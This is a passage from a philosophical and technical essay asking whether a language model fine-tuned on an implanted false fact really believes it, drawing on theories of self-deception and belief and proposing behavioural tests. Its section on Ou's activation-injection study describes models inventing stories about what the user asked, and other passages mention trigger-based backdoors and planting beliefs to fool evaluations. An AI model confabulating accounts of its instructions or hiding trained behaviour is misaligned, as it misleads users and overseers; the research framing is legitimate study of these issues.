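### Mele's motivated bias

In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) argues that ordinary self-deception needs neither an intention to deceive oneself nor two contradictory beliefs. He gives the example of Sam, whose wife is having an affair. She comes home late, makes excuses to go out and has appeared in public with another man. Sam reasons that she would hide an affair, so these public meetings must be innocent. His wish that she be faithful distorts how he interprets the evidence, but he never has to believe that she is unfaithful.

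Mele proposes that a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if four conditions hold. The belief is false, motivation biases how the person treats relevant data, this biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, and the person's data support the opposite conclusion better. He doesn't claim that every case of self-deception must meet all four.

One of the studies he cites shows how researchers can detect such a bias. In 1987, Ziva Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while men showed no such pattern. When the article described only modest dangers, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. Everyone who read a given article saw the same evidence, so the threat probably explains why heavy consumers doubted it.

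The cake model's claim is false, as Mele requires. It is less clear whether its data favour the opposite conclusion, because pretraining text supports 350°F but thousands of synthetic documents support 450°F. There is also no sign that the model treated these data in a biased way during training. A tester could look for bias afterwards by asking the model to assess two invented baking studies of equal quality, one supporting each temperature. But a model that was simply confident in 450°F might also judge the opposing study more harshly. To find motivated bias, the tester would have to vary something that works like Kunda's threat while keeping the evidence the same.

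Mele's doubts about a voice-recognition experiment also apply to truth probes. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices, including their own. Some didn't recognise their own voice, but their skin showed responses that usually accompany recognition. Gur and Sackheim took this as evidence of a second, unconscious belief. Mele replies that it may take less for the body to react to a voice than for the person to believe the voice is their own. Other researchers had found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the reaction might have indicated only familiarity. A probe that registers 350°F as true may likewise detect something that normally accompanies belief but can occur without it.

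### Can a training signal be a motive?

Davidson's and Mele's accounts of self-deception both require a motive, and the closest thing the cake model has to one is the training signal that changed its weights. If we treat each temperature as a single token, a gradient step on the raw scores in direct assertion training raises the score for "450" in proportion to 1 − P(450) and lowers the score for "350" in proportion to P(350). With the probabilities used earlier, these amounts are 0.99 and 0.90 at the start of training, and they shrink to 0.10 and 0.05 by the time P(450) has risen to 0.90 and P(350) has fallen to 0.05.

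The old answer therefore helps cause its own replacement, because training pushes hardest against it when the model is most confident of it. This looks a little like the case of Carlos, whose expectation of failure sets off his efforts to believe the opposite. But Carlos's wish to avoid a painful thought is part of his own mind, while the training signal comes from a program outside the model. The model need not represent that signal, which stops when training ends.

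Evolution is a closer comparison. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection favoured self-deception because people who don't consciously know that they are lying show fewer signs of nervousness. On that view, selection explains why people tend to deceive themselves, but it isn't their motive for doing so. Similarly, a training signal can explain why a model has a disposition without being something the model wants.

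Reinforcement learning could produce something more like a motive, because it can reward a model for reaching a conclusion through its own reasoning. If the model came to represent the expected reward and gave less weight to evidence against the rewarded answer, it would meet Mele's requirement fairly well. The tester could promise a reward for defending 450°F in some conversations and 350°F in others, then ask for a private assessment of the same two baking studies. If the model's assessment favoured whichever temperature was rewarded, that would be evidence of motivated bias. The model might also be giving the answer the tester seems to want, so the tester would have to ask for accuracy in both cases.

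### Rey's avowed and central attitudes

Georges Rey's account relies much less on how the split came about. Since the 1980s, he has distinguished between avowed attitudes, which a person sincerely expresses, and central attitudes, which guide her reasoning and action. In self-deception, the two differ. *Meta-atheism* (Rey, 2009) applies this idea of self-deception to religious avowal. For instance, someone might sincerely profess a doctrine but never rely on it when making plans.

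This distinction closely matches that between a model's assertion disposition and its inference disposition. A cake model that answers 450°F but consistently calculates with 350°F has something like an avowed attitude towards the first temperature and a central attitude towards the second. This description doesn't require an internal act of deception or a boundary between two beliefs of the same kind. It also fits assertion-level fine-tuning, which rewards the avowal.

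Rey's account needs the least adjustment for this reason, but it still needs some. A person's avowal is sincere, but it isn't clear what would make a model's answer sincere beyond a stable tendency to give it under different conditions. We would also need a reason to call the split self-deception and not just inconsistency, which brings back the question of motive. For a language model, it may be better to keep the distinction between avowed and central attitudes and drop the word "self-deception".

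The account works best when the central attitude is uniform. If the cake model uses 350°F for electricity estimates, 450°F for oven code and 350°F for safety rules, no single temperature guides its actions. Rey's distinction would then separate what the model asserts from what it does, but wouldn't determine what the model's central attitude is.

### Doublethink

Doublethink is Orwell's (1949) term in *1984* for the mental discipline of a totalitarian party's members, who hold two contradictory beliefs at once and accept both. A party member can forget an inconvenient fact, recall it for as long as it is useful and then forget it again. He must also forget that he has done this, so he no longer notices the conflict.

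Doublethink differs from self-deception on most accounts. The philosopher Risto Hilpinen notes that someone with explicitly contradictory beliefs would not be deceiving himself unless one of them were in some way hidden from him. In doublethink, both beliefs remain available for use. A party member can rely on the true production figures when he runs a factory and on the false ones when he praises the party, and he sincerely accepts whichever he needs.

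A tester would have to observe three things before applying the term to the cake model. The model would have to use both temperatures in its work, since storing the old one isn't enough. It would have to switch between them according to context in a way the tester could predict. And it would have to fail to register the conflict when both temperatures were relevant at once.

The last requirement is the hardest to test. A chat model without memory between conversations can't notice that today's answer contradicts yesterday's, so its failure to mention the contradiction isn't evidence. Both uses have to occur in a single reply, which the tester could prompt by asking for a cake recipe and the bakery's yearly electricity cost together. If the model wrote 450°F in the recipe and $25,200 as the cost, it would have used both temperatures in the same answer.

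The model might be poor at noticing inconsistencies in general. To check this, the tester could include an unrelated conflict, such as two different delivery dates for the same flour, and see whether the model points it out. If it reliably points out the dates but never the temperatures, the failure is specific to the cake claim. Even then, the model might register the temperature conflict internally without mentioning it. The tester could look for this with a probe trained to detect contradictions on other topics.

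The gravity model met some of these requirements, but it used the inverse cube law and rejected it in separate tasks, so the results don't show whether it would have noticed the conflict if it had faced both at once. Orwell's party members also practise doublethink deliberately, out of loyalty, so even a model that met all three requirements would resemble them only in how it used the two answers.

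### Models that defended injected beliefs

In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) studied how six open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters respond when their answers conflict with information in front of them. Ou asked each model for a haiku on one topic. While the model processed the request, Ou altered its activations using the state that the same model entered when preparing to write about another topic. This left the text of the prompt and the model's weights unchanged.

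For example, a model asked for a haiku about a cellphone reasoned that it had to write about a quark, and did so. When Ou made the models quote the request they had been given, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. For the four models whose final haikus were clear enough to score, 95 of 96 haikus were about the injected topic.

Warnings made little difference. Ou told the models that something was wrong, asked them to reread the request or named the true topic. The injected topic still appeared in 90 to 97 per cent of the haikus, and only 3 or 4 per cent were about the true topic alone. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 29 per cent of the reasoning traces after a warning contained an invented story about the user, such as the user asking for one topic and then correcting the request. These stories appeared in 46 per cent of traces when the warning named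 the true topic and 8 per cent when it was vague.

The models' reports also did not always match their behaviour. In 83 of the 90 cases where a warned model mentioned the true topic when quoting the request, its haiku still did not follow that topic. The opposite mismatch occurred in a smaller set of examples, in which Ou injected an instruction to write in French, reply with a sonnet or write no haiku. Asking whether the model was sure did not change its answer. After a specific correction, it wrote an ordinary English haiku, but its reasoning still treated the injected instruction as something the user had really requested and later changed.

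These last cases suggest that a model can correct its answer without correcting its belief. If a user insists on 350°F and the cake model then writes 350°F into the oven code, it may have returned to its original answer, or it may still treat 450°F as correct and regard 350°F as the user's preference. Its reasoning, or a later task in which the user's preference doesn't matter, could help distinguish these possibilities. But the evidence is thin because the three examples come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with one representative response for each test.

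Ou's experiment also shows that a model can attend to the truth without using it. In two of the models, attention to the true topic was higher than usual after the alteration. Removing that attention made the unaltered models' haikus lose the topic but had no effect on the altered models' haikus. A probe that finds 350°F in the cake model could likewise be detecting information that has little effect on the model's output.

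The results don't show that fine-tuning produces the same state. Ou changed activations during a single request, and the affected "belief" was about what the user had asked for, not about a fact in the world. Ou acknowledges that the change may have altered how the model perceived its input, in which case the model accurately reported a false perception. This also isn't a clear case of concealment or doublethink. Nothing shows that the models preferred the false account because it would mislead the user, and after a warning they often registered the conflict and explained it away.

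### Delusion as a comparison

People with delusions also defend claims against strong evidence but fail to act on them consistently. In the Capgras delusion, a person asserts that an impostor has replaced someone close to her, such as her husband. Yet she may never report her husband missing and may calmly share a bed with the supposed impostor. Bortolotti argues that many delusions are still beliefs, because ordinary beliefs can be just as irrational. Tumulty accepts the comparison but concludes that many delusions, like many irrational ordinary attitudes, are in-between states.

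Like Schwitzgebel, she distinguishes an inhibited disposition from a missing one. She adds that sometimes there is no clear difference between the two, and that a person in such a case is also in an in-between state. It might likewise be unclear whether the cake model's disposition to use 350°F is blocked or gone.

Tumulty also looks at how people respond when someone points out that their conduct doesn't fit what they claim to believe. A believer can change her behaviour, give up the claim or argue that the objection is mistaken. Even a bad argument counts, because it shows that she sees a need to make sense of her position. Tumulty cites interviews in which clinicians presented patients with facts that conflicted with their delusions. Of the 33 patients who sometimes acted on their delusions, 9 ignored the conflicting fact, compared with 45 of the 56 who didn't act on them. Only one patient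 in either group explained the fact in a way that preserved the delusion.

By this standard, the invented stories about users in Ou's experiment count in favour of belief much more than simply repeating the injected topic does. The fine-tuned models' arguments with Claude about implanted facts also count in favour of belief. But chat models learn to reply to almost any objection, so a fluent defence is weaker evidence from them than from a patient.

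A more informative test would show the cake model the conflict between its recipe and its electricity estimate, then give it a new task. A model moving towards belief in 450°F should recalculate the cost as $34,200 and use the higher temperature in the next estimate too. If it defends 450°F but keeps calculating with 350°F, the correction has affected only what it asserts. Tumulty's account would then place it in between, provided that nothing is inhibiting its use of 450°F.

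## Whether the question always has an answer

Suppose the cake model outputs 450°F whenever someone asks, in every wording and language, but uses 350°F in all its oven code and electricity estimates. Philosophers disagree about whether a tester who knew all of the model's tendencies would have anything left to learn about what it believes. Some think beliefs consist of such tendencies, while others think the tendencies are only evidence of something stored inside.

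### Tendencies and representations

Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, takes beliefs to consist of tendencies. Each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of tendencies that people associate with it. The stereotype for believing that cakes bake at 450°F would include saying so when asked, setting the oven to that temperature and being surprised by a recipe that gives 350°F. A person believes the claim if she matches the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and no single tendency is necessary or sufficient. He compares beliefs with personality traits. Someone who gets angry over small things and takes a long time to calm down is hot-tempered, and there is no further fact about whether he is hot-tempered underneath.

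Representationalists hold that believing something means standing in the right relation to a mental representation, an internal item that carries information and affects other processes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017, *Against dispositionalism*) say this is arguably the orthodox view in the philosophy of cognitive science. On this view, the cake model believes the new temperature only if it has stored a representation of that temperature and uses it in the right way.

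The two views can give different answers when models behave identically. Suppose two cake models give the same output to every prompt, but one has rewritten recall and the other has a late block that operates in every task. A dispositionalist who goes by behaviour would say that they believe the same thing, whereas a representationalist could say that their beliefs differ because the blocked model still retrieves 350°F. But that 350°F never affects anything the model does, so a representationalist who requires a belief to be used would also hesitate to call it a belief.

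### Do in-between cases favour dispositionalism?

Schwitzgebel's main argument for dispositionalism is that it handles in-between cases better than representationalism. A representation seems to be either present or absent, so representationalism appears to require a yes or no answer to whether Juliet, the professor whose conduct conflicts with her considered judgement, believes what she judges to be true. A dispositionalist can describe which tendencies she has without giving a yes or no answer.

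Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this overlooks the difference between storing a representation and accessing it. Someone who is forgetting an old acquaintance's name may be unable to recall it but still recognise it in a list. Access can vary in how many mental systems have it, how easily and under what conditions they get it, and how much the representation then influences behaviour. They think such cases seem to lack an answer because the descriptions leave out these details, which further tests could supply.

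They also argue that people keep beliefs in separate stores, or fragments, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street ran north–south, a railway ran east–west, and the two were parallel. Similarly, Juliet could have an egalitarian belief that guides her speech and planning and a racist one that guides her less deliberate behaviour. The cake model could store 450°F in a fragment it uses to answer questions and 350°F in one it uses for calculations.

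This would explain the model's behaviour only if the tester could identify the fragments without relying on that behaviour. An intervention that changed the estimates but not the statements, and another that did the reverse, would be reasonable evidence. Such experiments are much easier on an open-weight model than on a person, so the cake model is a better test of this explanation than Juliet.

Schwitzgebel also objects that if someone believes there are eight planets, it is unclear whether she believes there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an experimental question, because people should take longer to infer a claim than to retrieve a stored one. Response time would be less informative for a language model, which puts every token through the same layers. A tester could instead check whether the cake model needs to write out its reasoning to reach a consequence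 of the 450°F claim, although a model can make short inferences without doing so.

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) argues that in-between cases have different explanations. The forgotten name is a problem of access. Antonio, who is sure in church that a higher power exists but doesn't defend religion in debates, has two conflicting beliefs. Ben reads that a bridge is closed and drives towards it the next morning anyway, perhaps because habit or an older belief controls his actions when he is tired.

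They also deny that representationalists have to give a yes-or-no answer. A representation might influence someone every day or only once in her life, and it might affect all of her thinking or only a single subsystem. There is no general rule for how much influence it needs before she "really" believes the claim. This makes their position more plausible but reduces its advantage, because a complete account of the cake model's internals could also leave the question open.

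Moore and Botterill's main argument against dispositionalism is that a belief has no fixed behaviour of its own, because its effects depend on what else a person believes and wants. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena produces little typical behaviour beyond saying so when asked. Moore and Botterill conclude that tendencies are effects of beliefs combined with other mental states. The cake model's behaviour also depends on the goal it has been given. Even if it fully accepted 450°F as the right baking temperature, it should choose a different one for a user who wants a recipe that is certain to fail.

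### Schwitzgebel's reply

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel replies directly to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Superficialism about belief is the view that only readily observed facts determine what someone believes. For him, these facts include behaviour, conscious experience and the tendency to draw conclusions, but not brain states or the details of cognitive architecture.

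He imagines an alien whose internal structure is as different from ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, refuses to buy a pair and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests most of us would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but wouldn't say so of a creature with our internal structure and none of these tendencies. He thinks studying the underlying architecture is worthwhile, but that it produces a science of human or mammalian belief. In his view, a general account of belief shouldn't exclude other kinds of believer because of how they work inside.

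He also gives a practical argument. We care what a friend believes because we want to know what she would do, feel and infer. If we reserved "belief" for one kind of architecture, we would need another word for what she shares with a friend who has a different architecture, and that word would be more useful.

The paper suggests a partial answer to Moore and Botterill, though it doesn't discuss them. The tendencies in a stereotype hold only if other things are equal, and nobody could list them all. A person who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to put off an unwanted suitor. For Schwitzgebel, the tendency to do this in that situation is part of the belief. Moore and Botterill could reply that we recognise this tendency as part of the belief only by working out what follows from the belief's content and the person's goal. Schwitzgebel could accept that we reason this way and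 still deny that the content must exist as a separate item in the person's head.

The alien example is a convincing argument against making architecture part of the definition of belief. It is less convincing for someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because both versions have the same architecture and the tester wants to know what training changed. A surviving representation of 350°F is important for that purpose even if it isn't part of what the model believes.

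### Setting aside whether a model can really believe

In Schwitzgebel's full account, conscious experiences such as surprise are an important part of believing. A language model that had no such experiences would be at best an in-between believer of every claim, including that Paris is the capital of France. This problem is different from the cake model's in-between state.

To avoid having to settle whether AI systems are conscious, Schwitzgebel defines belief*, with an asterisk, in terms of behaviour alone. Roughly, a language model believes* a claim if it meets these conditions:

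- It consistently states the claim when asked.
- It often states or relies on the claim when it is relevant to something else.
- It rarely denies the claim or says that it doesn't know.
- It commonly draws the claim's straightforward consequences when they matter to its output.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

The cake model clearly meets the first condition for 450°F, but it fails the conditions about relevance and consequences. Schwitzgebel doubted that language models in general met the conditions, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an inconsistent answer about the periodic table in March 2025. That example is too old to show much about current models.

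In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes a claim if we can interpret its behaviour, by an appropriate method, as that of something that believes the claim. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. He thinks language models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, though not on every subject.

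In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. By Chalmers's standard, ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned users' remarks into questions, might have had a quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon feels that the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model is more than a matter of degree.

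Whatever the answer to that objection, replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" does not resolve the cake model's case. The model quasi-believes 450°F if we interpret its statements and 350°F if we interpret its estimates.

### Vagueness about how many tendencies are enough

Suppose a different cake model uses 450°F in eight out of ten practical tasks. Schwitzgebel says the case for calling something a belief gets stronger as more of the tendencies are present and as those present are more central to the stereotype. He gives no exact threshold, and lets the decision depend on who is describing the believer and why. A single tendency can also be partly present, for instance if the model uses 450°F in seven out of ten attempts at the same task.

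More testing would give a more precise figure than eight out of ten, but it could not show that eight is enough to count as belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief-like representations are also matters of degree, and they do not set a threshold either.

### Which thing has the belief

So far, "the cake model" has referred to a set of weights, which may be running in thousands of conversations at once. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware running it. Others attribute beliefs to a persona, which can appear in many conversations. A cake model could rely on 450°F when playing its usual assistant persona and on 350°F when playing another character. The weights would then have a mixed record, even though each persona was consistent.

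*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows how to measure some of this. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about uncertain questions, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. For each case, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each one. On average, about half of the variation in answers to the same question came from differences in the reasoning the model had written before answering.

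Smolin and Wilder then asked for several kinds of judgement after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict some of the answers from others that followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case were still predictive, but generally less so. This suggests that what a model appears to believe depends partly on its weights and partly on the individual conversation.

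For the cake model, the tester should therefore ask for a recipe and an electricity estimate in the same conversation, then repeat this in many new conversations. If the two tasks always agree within a conversation, but half the conversations use 450°F and half use 350°F, each conversation has a consistent answer. A tester who ran every task in a new conversation could mistake this for an in-between state. Slocum and colleagues' reasoning model could produce this pattern, because it tended to keep whichever version of a fact it adopted early.

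### When the context changes the belief

Testers usually find out what a model believes in one context and assume that it believes the same in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives reasons to doubt this assumption. The researchers told Gemini, a Google model, in a system prompt that it was Qwen. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this identity, although convincing evidence could do it. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In less plausible scenarios from an honesty test, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing.

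The researchers suggest that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it play a role. They also describe a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger. It might know the answer is false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. The cake model could similarly treat 450°F as correct in conversations about baking and 350°F as correct in conversations about programming. It would then have a definite belief about cakes in each context but no single belief across contexts.

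Comparing what the model says with what it does may not establish what it believes either. We can often infer the beliefs of people and animals from their actions if we know what they want, but we know much less about what a language model wants, if anything. A model that accepts 450°F and aims to be accurate could give the same answers as one that accepts 350°F and aims to repeat what it was trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that there may be no fact about which of several equally predictive descriptions is right.

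There is also no clear distinction between speaking and acting when a language model is only used for conversation. The cake model's oven code and its answer about baking are both text, so there is no obvious reason to treat the code as a better guide to what the model believes. This makes Rey's distinction between avowed and central attitudes harder to apply. Giving the model control of a real oven would help, because one of its outputs would then have a physical effect.

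### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder offer a way to test whether it is useful to say that a model has a belief at all. If a model has a degree of belief about something, that one number should predict its answers to many different questions about it. They assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which represents how strongly the model believes that something is true. For a yes-or-no decision a, they use this formula:

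logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z), where logit(z) = ln[z ÷ (1 − z)]

The logit turns a probability into log-odds. Each prompt has its own α, which makes "yes" more or less likely overall, and its own β, which determines how strongly the decision depends on z. β must be positive, so a stronger belief can never make "yes" less likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) = −α ÷ β.

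For example, suppose a model is prompted to recommend a medical test if the chance of disease is at least 20 per cent. With β = 2, a model that follows this instruction would have an α of about 2.77. It would recommend the test about 94 per cent of the time at z = 0.5, half the time at z = 0.2 and about 17 per cent of the time at z = 0.1.

The restrictions on the formula matter because a single number could encode any set of answers if the decoding rule were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder also assume that once z is known, one answer gives no further information about another. If the answers are related in some way that z doesn't capture, the predictions should be less accurate.

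They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains:

- Medicine: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, based on data from a US health survey.
- Werewolf, a game of hidden roles: whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf, based on what another player could see.
- Social science: which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

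Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers used 16 prompts for each case. In three prompts, they asked how likely the statement was, as a number or a choice between categories. In the other 13, they asked for a decision. One of these included no further terms, and the rest specified a probability threshold, what a bet could win or lose, or how much worse one kind of error was than the other. For instance, acting at a threshold of 20 per cent is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins four points or loses one.

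Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the likelihood answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order, as AUROC does. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

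The formula also predicted the strongest models' choices when the researchers tested a type of decision or a domain that they had not used to estimate it. Weaker models were much less predictable and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way. Their answers still varied with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have degrees of belief without representing them as consistent probabilities.

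The researchers then allowed two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, but this produced no detectable improvement in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. However, all 16 prompts were explicitly about the same uncertain fact, so there was little for a second number to explain. The experiment did not include tasks like the electricity estimate, where the model has to rely on a fact that the prompt doesn't mention.

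### A proposed test for implanted claims

Smolin and Wilder tested only released models, with no implanted claims, so applying their method to fine-tuning is a proposal and not something they have done. The tester would implant dozens of false claims and write two groups of prompts for each. Assertion prompts would ask about the claim directly, and inference prompts would set tasks that depend on it without mentioning it. Each response would count as 1 if it fitted the trained claim and 0 if it fitted the original answer. The tester would then compare two versions of the formula:

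- one number: both groups of prompts depend on the same z
- two numbers: assertion prompts depend on z₁ and inference prompts depend on z₂

The tester should estimate α and β from facts that fine-tuning did not touch, including some that the model is unsure about. If they were estimated from the implanted claims, a low α for every inference prompt could hide the difference between what the model states and what it uses. One number would then seem to be enough even if the model stated every trained claim and relied on none of them.

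The table gives an example with invented numbers. On the untouched facts, β is 2 for both groups of prompts, but α is lower for inference prompts (−1) than for assertion prompts (0), because models are somewhat less reliable at using facts in tasks than at stating them.

| Model | States the trained claim | Relies on it in tasks | z from statements | z from tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 95% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
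| Split | 95% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The revised model states the trained claims slightly more often than it uses them, but a single z of 0.81 predicts both rates. No single z works for the split model. A compromise of 0.5, for example, would predict rates of 50 per cent for stating the claims and 27 per cent for using them, and both are wrong.

One number should therefore be enough to predict new answers after belief revision, while two should predict them better under suppression or in an in-between state that separates assertion from inference. The tester would need to run the same comparison on control claims like the one about the invented dish, to rule out an ordinary failure of generalisation. One number would also be enough for a model that pretended consistently, so this test can't distinguish pretence from revision.

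It also cannot distinguish suppression from an in-between state, because either could produce a z₁ of 0.81 and a z₂ of 0.27. The two numbers measure only what the model does under the conditions tested. To tell the two states apart, the tester would have to intervene and see whether removing a block changes the model's statements.

Adding more numbers would not solve this problem. If some tasks relied on the trained claims and others did not, the inference prompts might need two numbers of their own. That result would fit an in-between state, but also a block that affected only some tasks. The choice of groups matters too, because detecting a split like the gravity model's would require a separate group of prompts for evaluating claims.

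### Facts and purposes

Much of the original question is factual on either theory of belief. Experiments can investigate which temperature the model uses in each task, whether its answer changes between conversations or personas, and whether one number predicts its behaviour. They can also investigate whether 350°F survives in the weights and whether removing a block would bring it back into use. A dispositionalist and a representationalist could therefore agree that a model is suppressing its old answer while disagreeing about what makes that answer a belief. The boundary of suppression is still vague, but there can be clear cases.

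How much of this evidence should count towards "belief" depends on why someone is asking. Safety researchers who want a model to believe that no test is under way need it to rely on that claim in everything it does during the test. Someone investigating whether a model lied should look at what the model relied on in the conversation where it made the statement, because an average over other conversations could mislead. For a researcher studying whether fine-tuning erases information, a stored answer matters even if the model never uses it.

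A bakery that lets the split cake model program its ovens should expect it to set them to 350°F, while someone predicting what the model will tell customers should expect 450°F. If neither has a reason to combine these predictions into one belief, the question of which temperature the model really believes in may have no further answer.
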